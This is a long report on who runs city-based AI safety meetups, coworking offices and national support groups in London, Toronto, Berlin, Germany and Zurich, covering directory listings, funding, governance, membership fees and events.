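# Who runs city-based AI safety meetups and coworking spaces

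## The AISafety.com directory and the kinds of city group it lists

City-based AI safety groups are organisations where people meet in person to discuss or work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI through technical research, policy or public education. Some only hold a monthly talk in a borrowed room, while others rent an office and employ staff. Unlike the student clubs that make up about half of local AI safety groups, they don't belong to a single university. A public directory at AISafety.com/communities lists both kinds, and *Meet people*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, directs readers there to find a group near them.

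People in the field call this work field-building, which means bringing newcomers into AI safety and supporting them with courses, events, career advice and office space. In *About*, Ryan Kidd, co-lead of the research-training programme MATS, describes the job as building the organisations, the supply of trained people and the infrastructure that safe development of AI will need. City groups do this on a small scale. *Join a community*, a page on the introductory site AISafety.info, lists support, networking and company as reasons to attend, typically at a weekly meetup with a talk or a workshop. It also points readers with no AI safety group nearby to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, and to the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong. Several city groups grew out of local EA chapters.

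In *Bridge funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*, AI Safety Australia & New Zealand made a more ambitious case for a shared office. It argued that people who sit near each other start unplanned collaborations, pass on information and solve problems sooner. It also argued that a physical office looks permanent and gives a government something it could fund. These last two reasons have more to do with how outsiders see the field than with the work done in the office. The organisation made all these arguments while asking for money to pay for an office.

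### From a shared document to a map

The directory began as a document that anyone could edit. Volunteers of Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a group that builds websites and other shared tools for people in AI safety, kept it on coda.io. Two contributors, zeshen and plex (both forum names), announced it in *A living document of AI safety communities* and asked readers to add missing groups and fix the descriptions, many of which were incomplete or out of date.

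The early list had 49 online communities and only 12 student groups, according to the volunteers' update under plex's announcement. One reader offered a list of about 40 university groups, most of which had no public presence online. Another asked for a column to separate online groups from in-person ones, and the volunteers added it.

Søren Elverlin, who founded the discussion group AI Safety Danmark in 2016, bought the AISafety.com domain in 2017. Elverlin, plex and colleagues launched the full site in May 2024 as a hub for lists of courses, funders, jobs, events and communities (*AISafety.com*, 2024). They ran it on volunteer labour and Elverlin's own money. About a year later, in a post probably dated 13 May 2025, Bryce Robertson announced an interactive map of "over 100" in-person communities. The communities page is now one of ten resource pages on the site. *New homepage for AI safety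 resources* reports that Robertson's user research found many regular visitors knew of only one or two of these pages.

An undated draft of the site's *About us* page lists Elverlin as project lead, Robertson as project manager, Melissa Samworth as designer and front-end developer, and plex as founder and advisor. In an undated forum profile, Robertson describes the role as leading AED. The project pays one full-time and one part-time salary, has more than 30 volunteers, and receives about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on the long-term survival of sentient life. Public information about local AI safety groups therefore depends on roughly one and a quarter paid jobs, which also cover the site's other lists.

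Each entry has a name, a one- or two-sentence description, and three fields. *Platform* records where people meet or talk, using "Local" for in-person meetings and the name of a service such as Discord, Slack or WhatsApp for the rest. *Activity level* is very active, active, semi-active or inactive. *Focus* shows whether AI safety is a group's main subject or gets only part of its attention. No field records who runs a group, when it began or who pays for it, so those facts have to come from the groups' own pages, official registers and grant records.

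By April 2025 Robertson had replaced ad hoc upkeep with a schedule. The team checks the list of communities every three months and "maybe" asks organisers for an update every six months. It checks communities less often than some other lists, such as events, which it checks twice a week, and funders' application status, which it checks every fortnight. Visitors can propose a listing or a correction through buttons on the site, and the maintainers also make changes when they see relevant news. For example, when the Toronto office Trajectory Labs was announced, Robertson added it to the site's separate map of AI safety organisations. Even if the team never misses a check, a group that folds can keep its old label for up to three months.

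### What the March 2026 version contains

A preview copy of the directory, *Communities* (2026), is dated 30 March 2026. It has 213 entries, 150 of which include "Local" among their platforms. The table sorts those 150 by the maintainers' descriptions. University groups are tied to one university or to student organisers. Spaces mainly offer desks, rooms or beds, and networks cover a country or a wider region. City groups are the entries for a single city that have none of these features.

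| Kind of entry | Entries | Of these, inactive | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 79 | 5 | Oxford AI Safety Initiative, Stanford AI Alignment |
| City group | 26 | 4 | AI Safety Berlin, Toronto AI Safety, Stockholm AI Safety |
| Fixed coworking or event space | 10 | 0 | London Initiative for Safe AI, Singapore AI Safety Hub |
| Temporary or residential space | 4 | 1 | Impact Hubs, Pause House |
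| National or regional network | 25 | 0 | AI Safety Hungary, AI Safety Brazil |
| Other | 6 | 0 | PauseAI, Rationality Meetups |
| **All in-person entries** | **150** | **10** | |

City groups and fixed spaces together come to 36 entries, a little under a quarter of the total.

The counts of "over 100" in May 2025 and 150 in March 2026 don't show that the number of communities grew by up to half, because "over 100" is a minimum and Robertson gave no rule for what counted as a community. Without the networks, the six miscellaneous entries and the inactive groups, the March 2026 list has 109 entries, which would also fit "over 100". *Join a community* gives a lower figure, about 60, also without a rule. Some of the difference between such totals may come from how thoroughly people searched. For example, 18 of the 79 university entries have the note "no website", so a web search would probably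 have missed them.

The "Local" tag is also an unreliable way to find city groups. It includes the European Network for AI Safety, which connects organisers across Europe, but omits the meetup group Montreal AI Safety, Governance, and Ethics, whose only listed platform is "Other". AI Safety Poland is listed only under Facebook, though its organisers have held meetups in four cities.

A group's name often doesn't show whether it belongs to a university. AI Safety Amsterdam, AI Safety Utrecht, AI Safety Barcelona and AI Safety Gothenburg sound like city groups, but the maintainers describe them as university groups. This report counts AI Safety Maastricht and the Eindhoven AI Safety Team as city groups because their descriptions mention no university, though two-line descriptions are too short to confirm that they are separate from the universities in those cities. Zurich AI Safety is a borderline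 case in the other direction, since the maintainers place it at ETH Zurich.

The directory describes the Sydney AI Safety Space as free office space at the University of Sydney, so a reader might assume it is a campus facility and never ask for a desk. But on the event page for AI Safety ANZ's *Sydney Watch Party*, the hosts give its address as a building called Broad Church in the suburb of Chippendale and offer the desks to anyone interested in AI safety. The directory's description may be left over from an earlier arrangement, since the hub for which AI Safety Australia & New Zealand sought bridge funding was to be in the university's Sydney Knowledge Hub.

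The directory can also mention a city group only within a national group's entry. Cape Town's coworking space, for example, appears only in the description of AI Safety South Africa.

### What the activity labels show

The directory rates ten of the 26 city groups as very active, five as active, seven as semi-active and four as inactive. Five of the seven semi-active groups are in Australia and New Zealand. The fixed spaces are more active, with eight rated very active and two active. This is as one would expect, since tenants use an office every working day, while a meetup can go a season without meeting and still have a web page.

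The directory doesn't define its activity labels, and they don't track how often groups meet. AI Safety Berlin usually meets once a month, AI Safety Tokyo holds a monthly study group, and Stockholm AI Safety holds an event every other Wednesday. All three are labelled "very active". The Sydney AI Safety Space has an office and a weekly meetup but is labelled only "active". The labels also don't measure attendance, money or quality of work. They are best read as the maintainers' impression, on a given date, of whether the group would answer a newcomer's message.

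"Inactive" is the most useful of the four labels. The March 2026 version of the directory applies it to Munich AI Alignment (MAIA), although the group's EA Forum page still presents it as a hub for research, coworking and reading. The directory is more likely to be current because its listings are checked regularly. But a city with an inactive group may still have other active ones. In May 2026 PauseAI (2026), a movement that campaigns for a pause in AI development, invited people to its first Munich meetup, in German and for a general audience. Similarly, Safe AI London is inactive, while other groups in London are busy.

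The label also doesn't show why a group stopped. Two entries include the reason, and neither reason has much to do with local interest in AI safety. The student group in Uppsala lapsed when its original organiser ran out of time, and the founders of Ithaka Berlin, a shared-living project, put it on hold because the city already had another one.

Labels also change between versions. An undated second copy of *Communities* lists the Cambridge Long View Initiative and a student group in Rotterdam as active, but the copy of 30 March 2026 lists both as inactive. For a group that depends on one or two people, a label several months old is weak evidence of whether the group is active now.

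### Meetups, coworking spaces and staffed nonprofits

City groups usually take one of three forms, and the main difference between them is what they have to pay for.

A volunteer meetup has organisers but no employees or premises. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Meetup* followed a typical programme, with doors at 19:15, a talk with questions at 19:45, announcements and pitches at 20:30, and then open discussion. Newcomers were welcome, and 43 people went. Such evenings are cheap to run. BlueDot Impact, a London-based organisation that runs introductory AI safety courses, gave AI Safety Poland $4,800, approving the grant in less than two hours. AI Safety Poland expected the money to cover most of the local costs of five events, or a little under $1,000 each.

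A coworking space is a shared office where people from different organisations, or from none, work side by side, and its first cost is rent. *1 year lease launch New Zealand's first AI safety co-working space*, a bid on the charitable funding site Manifund, put a year's lease and running costs at $18,900. That would cover a private room of about 55 square metres with six to twelve desks, plus a large venue once a month for events of up to 100 people. Each desk would cost roughly $1,600 to $3,200 a year, excluding day-to-day expenses, which the applicants planned to cover from membership fees.

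A staffed nonprofit pays people to run programmes and often an office. It needs a legal entity that can hold money and employ staff, either its own or a fiscal sponsor's. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations on a project's behalf. The Sydney AI Safety Space, whose fiscal sponsor is Good Ancestors Ltd, shows the difference from a bare office in its budget for the financial year to mid-2027. Its directors at the time of the appeal, Hunter Jay and Zac Broeren, asked for at least US$20,000 to keep the desks open until July 2027. Their target was US$86,000, and most of the extra money would go to a part-time community manager and up to twelve grants of A$6,000 for new projects.

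Larger offices have needed larger donors, such as Open Philanthropy, which has paid for several AI safety coworking spaces. This grant-maker, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so earlier grants usually appear under the old name.

A city group may get practical help as well as money from outside. National organisations such as Safe AI Germany and AI Governance and Safety Canada support AI safety work or groups across a whole country, and much of their help is administrative. The clearest account of such help comes from AI Safety Collab, a Europe-wide project of the European Network for AI Safety. It takes applications and runs the back end of an introductory course so that local organisers can concentrate on their own members. The summer 2025 round offered an eight-week course and an optional four-week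 project phase, with templates, training for discussion leaders and help with publicity. The organisers report a 63% completion rate for earlier rounds. The network also holds monthly calls for organisers, which gergo advertised along with a newsletter in *There are now monthly coordination calls*.

National bodies also supply events. AI Safety ANZ organised an online panel on an Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI, and 26 people gathered in Sydney to watch it. City offices can help national efforts in turn. Trajectory Labs, a city office, joined BlueDot Impact and the national organisation in supporting BlueDot's *Canada AI Safety*, a nationwide online gathering.

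In Poland, the organisers of the national group, AI Safety Poland, arranged or co-hosted the meetups in Warsaw, Poznań, Kraków and Wrocław. None of the four cities has its own entry in the directory. AI Safety Poland is formally a project of another organisation.

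## London and Toronto: funded offices and the meetups around them

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs a shared office for AI safety researchers near Old Street in London. It opened in September 2023, and most of the people behind it came from MATS, a research-training programme. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who directed MATS together, founded LISA with Mike Brozowski, who had managed the programme's business operations in London. When James Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced the centre, they listed a team of six: the three founders, Fox as research director, Joe Murray as operations lead and Nina Wolff-Ingham as office manager. Brozowski was operations director. At the time, Henry Sleight, Jessica Rumbelow, Marius Hobbhahn, Jamie Bernardi and Callum McDougall sat on an advisory board that represented the organisations in the building.

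The founders wanted to help people who had finished their training but had no job. AI safety had so few posts that even strong MATS graduates and new PhDs struggled to find one. Those who carried on alone got less done, and some had to set up a legal entity before they could accept a grant. The founders argued that an ordinary coworking space wouldn't help much, because researchers wanted to talk freely about sensitive work and to find someone nearby who could spend ten minutes criticizing a new idea. London suited the plan because the major AI companies had offices there, the government was taking an interest, and many capable engineers were unwilling or unable to move to California.

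The first residents included BlueDot Impact, the research company Leap Labs, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. Training programmes including ARENA, LASR Labs, the PIBBSS fellowship and the extension phase of MATS also used the rooms. By early 2025 LISA also housed Pivotal Research, Catalyze Impact, and individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities.

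It is hard to tell how much the office contributed to their work. In an early appeal on Manifund, LISA listed five recent papers whose authors worked mainly from its premises, including *The Reversal Curse*, on why models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". But four of the five came out in September 2023, the month the office opened, so the authors must have done most of the work before then. The list shows that LISA attracted productive researchers from the start.

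### Admission, desks and prices

At first the research director, the operations director and the advisory board decided who could join, so existing tenants helped choose new ones. They looked for a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and for what the founders called humility and curiosity. This brought expert judgement to admissions, but it could also favour people who thought like the existing tenants. The founders recognised the risk of groupthink and promised to support a wide range of research approaches, partly so that the approaches wouldn't all fail together.

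In May 2024 LISA offered affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation memberships. By December 2025 its *Membership overview* listed only visiting and organisation memberships. Visiting members could use the communal areas, join the Slack workspace and reserve a place to work. Organisation members could also reserve fixed desks and private offices, run events and host training programmes. Individuals could still work there, but they now seemed to need an organisation to get the privileges of a resident. This is a noticeable shift, because LISA's founders had worried so much about researchers working alone.

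LISA originally hosted a limited number of short-term visitors for free and charged long-term residents according to their circumstances. In August 2025 it charged £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month for a hot desk, which was any unoccupied desk, first come, first served. A dedicated place cost £648 a month. Lunch and dinner cost an extra £8.50 a meal or £340 a month. LISA offered to consider lower rates for people whose finances would otherwise keep them from doing leading research.

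These fees probably don't cover the cost of a place. In an early budget, LISA estimated that staff wages and a minimal office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or about £8,000 per researcher at the exchange rate it used. A dedicated place at the 2025 price comes to £7,776 a year including VAT, and hot-desking to £5,400.

### Trustees, directors and a search for a chief executive

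LISA's legal name is Safe AI London Ltd, so it is easy to confuse with the inactive group Safe AI London. It is unclear whether the two were ever connected.

The company was formed on 19 June 2023. Endole's summary of company filings, *Safe Ai London Ltd*, shows that the company adopted new articles on 25 July 2024 and that Brozowski, Fox and Smith left its board the same day. Brozowski and Fox kept their jobs as directors of operations and research. Because English charities normally have unpaid trustees, the change looks like preparation for charitable status, which followed on 14 January 2025. The charity's two purposes, according to the Charity Commission's register entry, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, are to advance education in AI safety, including through research and public debate, and to protect the public by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI.

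In September 2025 the charity had five trustees: Charles Ciumei KC as chair, David Norman, Andrew Sutton, Adam Gleave and Kidd. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, in a copy from May 2026, lists the same five and Connor Campbell, who joined on 19 March 2026. Two of the six have close ties to the research community that LISA serves. LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers* lists Gleave as chief executive of the research organisation FAR AI. Kidd co-leads MATS and advises Pivotal Research and Catalyze Impact, both of which have used the office. Such trustees know what tenants need, but they could have a conflict of interest in decisions about space or prices.

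Until 2025 LISA had no chief executive. Early that year it advertised the post at £95,000 to £125,000. The chief executive would lead five full-time staff, raise money, coordinate admissions and report to the trustees. A reader who asked who had been running LISA was told that Brozowski and Fox led it together.

It is unclear who got the job, or who leads the staff as of December 2026. The charity register doesn't settle this, because trustees oversee a charity but don't necessarily manage its office. At least one of the two earlier leaders has moved on. Schmidt Sciences' staff profile *James Fox* describes Fox as LISA's former research director and now the head of the funder's AI Safety Science programme.

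### LISA's grants

Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for the first six months. Open Philanthropy has since become the main known donor, with four grants totaling about $3.4 million.

| Amount | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| £640,000 ($821,248), over two years | Coworking space in London | Uncertain |
| $237,000 | General support | Uncertain |
| £563,600 ($739,105) | General support | Probably July 2024 |
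| £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | General support | March 2025 |

Only the last grant's date is firm. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) describes that grant as following support in July 2024. The July award was probably the £563,600, which Open Philanthropy describes as following support in November 2023. The November award was presumably either the grant specifically for the coworking space or the $237,000 for general support.

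LISA's founders had hoped to fund more than a basic office. In their early budget, subsidised desks for individuals and new organisations would raise the yearly cost to $2.28 million, and ten research fellowships at about $100,000 each would bring it to roughly $3.74 million. If the March 2025 grant was for a single year, it would have paid for the basic office and less than half of the desk subsidies. The chief executive's duties included finding more donors and new sources of income, which suggests LISA knew how much it depended on a few funders.

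### Is LISA redundant?

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in the same year that LISA opened. Fox and colleagues called it a misconception that LISA might be unnecessary with a state institute and other new initiatives in the same city. They said the institute concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models, while LISA would make room for more fundamental research. The two also worked together in a sense, because Apollo Research was a tenant of LISA and a partner of the institute. Fox and colleagues thought it was good for the field to have more institutes and for researchers to have a choice.

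The argument about research subjects depends on what the institute studies, which can change as it grows. In 2026 CAIF, the Cooperative AI Foundation, described the institute as having grown from dozens of staff to hundreds over about two years. The difference in function is more likely to last, because a government institute hires people to work on its own programme and doesn't provide office space for a three-person charity. LISA also counted it as a success when residents left for the institute, so a larger institute gives LISA's members more jobs to move into.

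A related worry was that the best researchers would all join AI companies anyway. The founders didn't object to that, as long as the jobs were in AI safety. They added that companies neglected many lines of research, and that people pursuing those would still need a base.

Other offices are closer substitutes for LISA than the state institute is. LISA's founders wrote that no other office in London was only for AI safety professionals. In 2025 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, experimented with coworking space and networking events in its new London office.

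### Where newcomers go in London

Arcadia Impact also has an office and an events programme in London. It has aimed its events at students and young professionals who haven't yet encountered the arguments about AI safety, whereas LISA has concentrated on people already doing relevant research. Most users of Arcadia's office work independently or are the only person there from their organisation, while LISA mainly houses whole organisations and training programmes. Arcadia also admits people who work on subjects other than AI safety. The two have no formal connection, though a few people have signed up to both offices. A student new to AI risk would do better to start with Arcadia, and a MATS graduate finishing a paper would probably fit in better at LISA.

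The division is less clear for events, because LISA has begun to recruit beginners too. Its mixer *How can I make AI go well?* had short talks and speed networking, and gave priority to people without an AI safety job. Outside groups have also used the building. The first *Women in AI Safety London Meetup* (2024) took place there in August 2024, with a talk by Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI. In May 2026, LISA's calendar included a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, a talk on automating AI control research, and two hackathons with BlueDot Impact. The calendar also had a free tier open only to approved members.

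Other gatherings are for people already in the field. LISA invited 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes to *Dine & Align*, a dinner with its own community, and 61 people went. Visitors could get advice on a problem from people outside their usual team, much the same benefit the founders expected from shared desks.

Newspeak House, on Bethnal Green Road, is the other main venue. It calls itself the London College of Political Technology and isn't an AI safety group, but it lends its hall to several. AI Safety London held its first session there, with talks by Kabir Kumar of AI-Plans, on evaluating whether models behave as intended, and Andrew Martin of the security company Control Plane. Martin argued that cybersecurity already has the standards and audits that AI safety lacks, so security practitioners could turn research into working safeguards. The group set up a Telegram chat, invited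 everyone for drinks afterwards and planned to stream its talks.

It is unclear who organises AI Safety London, when that session took place, or whether the group has met again, so newcomers should check the chat before relying on it as a regular meetup.

The hall has also hosted people with quite different interests. The *Paperclip Club AI Safety Meetup* brought together technical researchers from different laboratories when few of them had met. Participants could propose their own discussions, though the main purpose was to make friends. The booking page, *Paperclip Club (AI Safety Meetup)*, lists Edward Saperia, Luke Thorburn and Francis Rhys Ward as hosts. PauseAI held a public panel in the same building. Some of the college's own students studied AI safety as outsiders. Newspeak House's *Origins and metaphors of ‘AI Safety’* was one session of a study group for the 2025/26 course, open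 only to its faculty and fellowship candidates.

LIaiSE (2026), short for London Interface for AI Safety, is a newer group that helps generalists and people without a technical background find a way into the field. It invited people to its first pub mixer on 16 July 2026, which had no agenda. EA UK, a national effective altruism organisation, keeps a London calendar that lists many of these events, including evenings at both LISA and Newspeak House.

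### Trajectory Labs and the Toronto meetup

In Toronto, one organisation does more of this work: Trajectory Labs, a nonprofit with an office in the city centre. It has operated since 1 January 2025 with funding from Open Philanthropy. Mario Gibney and Juliana Eberschlag, its managers at the time, announced it that year. More than 30 people then had 24-hour access to the office, and they had lunch together twice a week. The office was free for people the managers admitted.

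Trajectory Labs had a more mixed membership than LISA's founders had planned for London. They had intended to take mainly residents with a record of good research, whereas Trajectory Labs also gave desks to people who were still building one. Some of its members worked full time in AI safety, mostly on their own or remotely for nonprofits such as FAR AI and the forecasting group Epoch AI. Others were students, recent graduates, professionals changing careers, or volunteers on related projects.

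This makes the office part of the training route as well as a workplace. Its managers described three programmes: the workspace, events, and a peer network through which members find mentors and collaborators. The office held several private and public events each week, from lunches and informal meetups to formal presentations and weekend hackathons. A visitor could attend a public talk first and apply for a desk later.

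Those figures cover the office's first year. It is unclear how many people use it now, how many staff it employs, or whether its funding has changed.

The Toronto AI Safety meetup is a separate group rather than a programme of the office, though the two are closely linked. In 2025, Giles Edkins was both an organiser of the meetup and a member of Trajectory Labs while finishing the MATS extension. The meetup was therefore already running when the office was announced, but its founding date and other organisers are uncertain.

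Trajectory Labs has a similar personal tie to the national organisation, AI Governance and Safety Canada, whose policy lead in 2025, Kathrin Gardhouse, was a member of the Toronto office. Both organisations also supported BlueDot Impact's nationwide online gathering. They appear to be separate organisations that cooperate, since the office named Open Philanthropy as its funder and presented AI Governance and Safety Canada only as a member's employer.

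### How the offices and meetups divide the work

In both cities the office selects its members, but anyone can attend the open meetup. The cities differ more in what happens to newcomers after their first evening. In London they can choose among several hosts, including Arcadia Impact, LIaiSE and whoever has booked Newspeak House, so LISA can keep most of its space for established researchers and organisations. But to go from free talks to a regular desk at LISA, a newcomer has to pass its admission process and pay £450 a month, unless an employer or subsidy covers the fee.

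Trajectory Labs' office in Toronto hosts public talks and provides desks, which were free when it opened. That makes it easier for a student or someone between jobs to go from attending talks to working there, and it leaves less for the separate meetup to add. It also makes the office more dependent on one grant. If Open Philanthropy's support ended, Trajectory Labs would have to start charging or find another donor, whereas a volunteer meetup could continue in any room someone would lend.

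## Berlin and Zurich: volunteer networks and their national partners

AI Safety Berlin describes itself as a network of Berliners working in research, policy and field-building. It has operated without an office of its own, meeting in a technology company's office, in two commercial coworking spaces and at a private university.

Manuel Allgaier is AI Safety Berlin's most visible organiser. In an EA Forum profile from April 2026 or later, Allgaier mentions working on the group and having directed EA Berlin and EA Germany. Allgaier dated those two jobs to 2019–21 and 2021–22 when introducing a role-play evening about AI risk. The event pages list most of the other hosts by first name only. Alex and Trevor answer questions about desks, Julian signed an invitation with them, and Guy co-hosted a talk evening.

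It is unclear when the network began or whether it pays anyone. It was holding open meetups by March 2025, when *Berlin AI Safety Meetup March 2025* (GuyP, 2025) invited people to discuss a new paper on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely.

Its events since then have varied a lot in size. The attendance figures come from the booking pages, so they may include people who signed up but did not attend.

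| Event | Date | People who went |
|---|---|---|
| Talk evening on recent developments in AI | Probably early 2025 | 43 |
| AI Futures Forum, with BlueDot Impact | Announced 10 June 2025 | 76 |
| Governance meetup, by invitation only | Uncertain | 11 |
| Two lunches with coworking | Uncertain | 22 and 9 |
| Europe 2031 evening at the Hertie School | Uncertain | 206 |

The talk evenings are the simplest format. The group held *Berlin AI Safety Meetup April 2025* (2025) at an office of the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Markov, a Berlin-based researcher at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, spoke about three ways AI could cause harm: people could misuse it, it could pursue goals its makers never intended, or it could slowly erode human influence. Markov had also given the talk on recent developments.

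BlueDot Impact's *AI Futures Forum* lasted most of a day. It opened with one- to three-minute talks and small-group discussions. After lunch, participants set their own agenda. BlueDot wanted stronger communities in countries like Germany, which it called an "AI Middle Power", as well as the usual policy hubs such as Washington and Brussels.

The governance meetup was for a much narrower group. Allgaier and Hecker, in *AI Governance Berlin*, counted at least 10 people working professionally on AI governance in the city and more than 30 others with relevant policy expertise. They suspected that many of these people didn't know each other, so they revived an earlier series of meetups and invited only those who had spent at least 50 hours studying or working in the field. They hoped for 12 to 20 guests, and 11 came.

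By far the largest event was AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right*, which the network organised with the Hertie AI Policy Initiative, a student-led group at the Hertie School. It was about *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe ends up economically and politically sidelined. Two of the scenario's co-authors, Philip Fox and Maximilian Negele, took questions and then hosted discussion tables. Newspaper coverage of the scenario in several countries and the policy students on site probably explain much of the turnout of 206, so it isn't a good measure of how many people regularly attend AI Safety Berlin's events.

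### Who pays for the desks in Berlin

AI Safety Berlin rents desks and lets people use them for free on its coworking days. Its *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk* offered free desks from 10:00 to 17:00 in a coworking space for freelancers and start-ups. Visitors paid about €10 for lunch at a nearby canteen. People who wanted to work there regularly could take out a Machwerk membership, and AI Safety Berlin mentioned discounts and sponsorships for those who needed them.

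The network has a similar arrangement at the Cambridge Innovation Center (CIC), a larger commercial building. According to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ CIC*, its desks there are next to the Berlin node of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. The CIC days also include a talk or workshop after lunch. At AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*, for example, Ben Balde described a campaign to win lawmakers' support for preventing human extinction from AI.

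It is unclear who funds AI Safety Berlin. The sums are probably small, since the network rents a few desks in someone else's building and doesn't have to staff an office. If the money ran out, the talks could continue, but newcomers would lose the chance to work alongside people already in the field.

### Safe AI Germany

Germany had several local AI safety groups before it had a national organisation for them. Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician who had worked at Epoch AI, started Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) in January 2026. Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* (2026) lists Wang as SAIGE's founder. The early team included Manon Kempermann, who had founded AI Safety Saarland, as technical programme lead, and Tzu Kit Chan, who had done operations work for MATS, as executive advisor.

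SAIGE argued that Germany has plenty of suitable people but almost none go into work on the safety of advanced AI. The country has about 300,000 new science and engineering students a year and the EU's highest share of master's degrees in those subjects. SAIGE thought graduates went into ordinary industry jobs because they lacked the context and contacts to do anything else.

This may be true, but it leaves out the problem LISA's founders saw in London, where well-trained people couldn't find jobs. If jobs are the main shortage, a national training programme will mean more people competing for them. SAIGE partly allowed for this by counting founding a new organisation or advising policymakers unpaid as successes alongside employment. It also listed the risk that participants might not get hired and might go back to standard tech jobs, in which case the money would have been wasted.

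SAIGE also expected the field's name to cause trouble. German engineers usually associate "Sicherheit" with industrial safety standards or data privacy, so "AI safety" can sound like compliance work to them. The team planned to use the vocabulary of reliability engineering to get their attention, and then talk about the larger risks.

Wang paid for SAIGE personally at first. The team then asked for donations on Manifund, where Wang had the minimum needed for the project to go ahead lowered from $50,000 to $5,000. Wang was the only full-time worker for the first six months, and Johannes Koch had joined full time by about November 2026. It is unclear how much SAIGE has raised or who pays the two of them. SAIGE also named its dependence on Wang, its director, as a risk, since the project could stall if Wang burned out.

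Most of SAIGE's early work took place online. Nearly 300 people registered for BlueDot Impact's *Launch*, a joint virtual meetup in March 2026. SAIGE then ran a three-month research incubator, in which mentors supervise participants' projects, and accepted 22 of 69 mentor applicants. A separate "Pivot Track" helps mid-career people change fields and had 43 applicants before the launch.

SAIGE held its first in-person session, *Talent Needs in AI Safety* (2026), in Berlin on 28 April 2026 at the Foresight Institute, its partner organisation. Tilman Räuker of Pivotal Research spoke to 85 attendees about what kinds of people the field lacks. The venue was probably next door to the desks that AI Safety Berlin has rented at CIC.

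### How the national and city groups divide the work

AI Safety Berlin gives people in the city regular chances to meet. SAIGE offers courses, mentors and career help to people anywhere in Germany, including those in towns with no group. A local organiser who commented on SAIGE's funding appeal said that running a reading group is useful but often doesn't lead to the introductions that change someone's career. A community builder in Berlin added that a national AI safety day would be hard to arrange without an organisation behind it. Both were recommending SAIGE to donors, so their praise for the team is weak evidence of its quality, but their comments are better evidence of what local groups lacked.

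SAIGE also helps start city groups. In February 2026 it reported supporting new ones in Frankfurt, Bonn and Kassel, and a later list had Nuremberg instead of Kassel. In *AI Safety Meetup (for professionals, researchers, students and curious minds)*, the Frankfurt AI Safety Meetup invited people to a café for an open discussion that required no prior knowledge. The format was similar to a Berlin evening, but smaller.

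SAIGE's more ambitious help for local organisers depends on funding. It hoped to set up a registered association and shared software to reduce their administrative work, and to hold a national retreat for them every six months. By early 2026, Wang had spent a weekend with organisers from Aachen and Saarland and wanted to include Berlin and Tübingen in a larger one. So SAIGE seems to have consulted AI Safety Berlin, but there is no sign that the group became a SAIGE branch.

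The division could become less clear in Berlin, where SAIGE has a representative for in-person events and plans a residential fellowship. The fellowship wouldn't compete with a monthly meetup, but SAIGE's public talks might draw on the same speakers and audience.

### The European network's shared course

The European Network for AI Safety operates above the national level and runs the shared introductory course AI Safety Collab. The course's reported completion rate of 63% is hard to judge without knowing whether the organisers counted everyone they admitted or only those who came to the first session. The rate also doesn't show what participants did afterwards.

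SAIGE considered offering a version of the course timed to German semesters, whose dates differ from those in most other countries. It reasonably put the idea off because its incubator was already going to include an introduction to the field, and because it didn't know how much effect such a course has. A shared course saves a volunteer a lot of preparation, so it may be most useful to a group that has no programme yet.

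The European and national bodies also share people. Wang had helped with AI Safety Collab before founding SAIGE. In early 2026 SAIGE's leadership advisors included the directors of EA UK and EA Switzerland. The EA UK director had previously directed the European network, and EA Switzerland is the national effective altruism organisation behind much of the activity in Zurich.

### Zurich AI Safety, from reading group to paid director

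Zurich AI Safety began as a reading group, Zurich AI Alignment (ZAIA). In 2022 it started to organise talks, social gatherings and courses for people in the Zurich area. Volunteers still ran everything in 2025, when its AI Futures talks drew up to 40 newcomers a session. The group also holds a monthly meetup with no talk or agenda. One summer meetup, *AI Futures Unplugged*, drew 57 people.

The group works more like a city group than a university group, although the AISafety.com directory lists it at ETH Zurich. It serves students from both of the city's main universities and wants to reach experienced staff at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft.

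In 2025, Zurich AI Safety began looking for one or two directors before it had the money to pay them. It was applying for funding with EA Switzerland and warned that the best candidates might have to apply for their own grants (Zurich AI Safety, 2025). By early 2026 it had the money. The group, which then had seven volunteers, advertised a full-time post for 14 months from May 2026 at CHF 75,000 a year, or CHF 87,500 in salary over the full term. Finalists would have an hour-long call with the group's "main funder", whom it didn't name.

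The job had changed in the meantime. In the 2025 version, the director would support new student groups around the country and turn Zurich AI Safety into a national organisation. The 2026 version still mentioned Switzerland, but its first duty was individual career advice, followed by outreach to senior people in Zurich's technology companies. One person could plausibly do the 2026 job in 14 months. The director would also have to hold volunteers to their commitments and step in when they fell behind, which suggests that this tends to be a problem in groups without staff.

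It is unclear who became director, but some of the planned work moved ahead. The director was to organise the group's first retreat, and Zurich AI Safety scheduled a community retreat for 24–26 July 2026 in Richterswil, on Lake Zurich.

### The Zurich AI Safety Day

The volunteers' largest project was the Zurich AI Safety Day on 27 September 2025, which they hosted with BlueDot Impact. More than 350 people applied and more than 200 took part. BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day* advertised parallel sessions on technical research and governance, accounts from people who had changed careers, and a fair where organisations would look for staff and collaborators. More than 20 organisations sent representatives, including the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and FAR AI.

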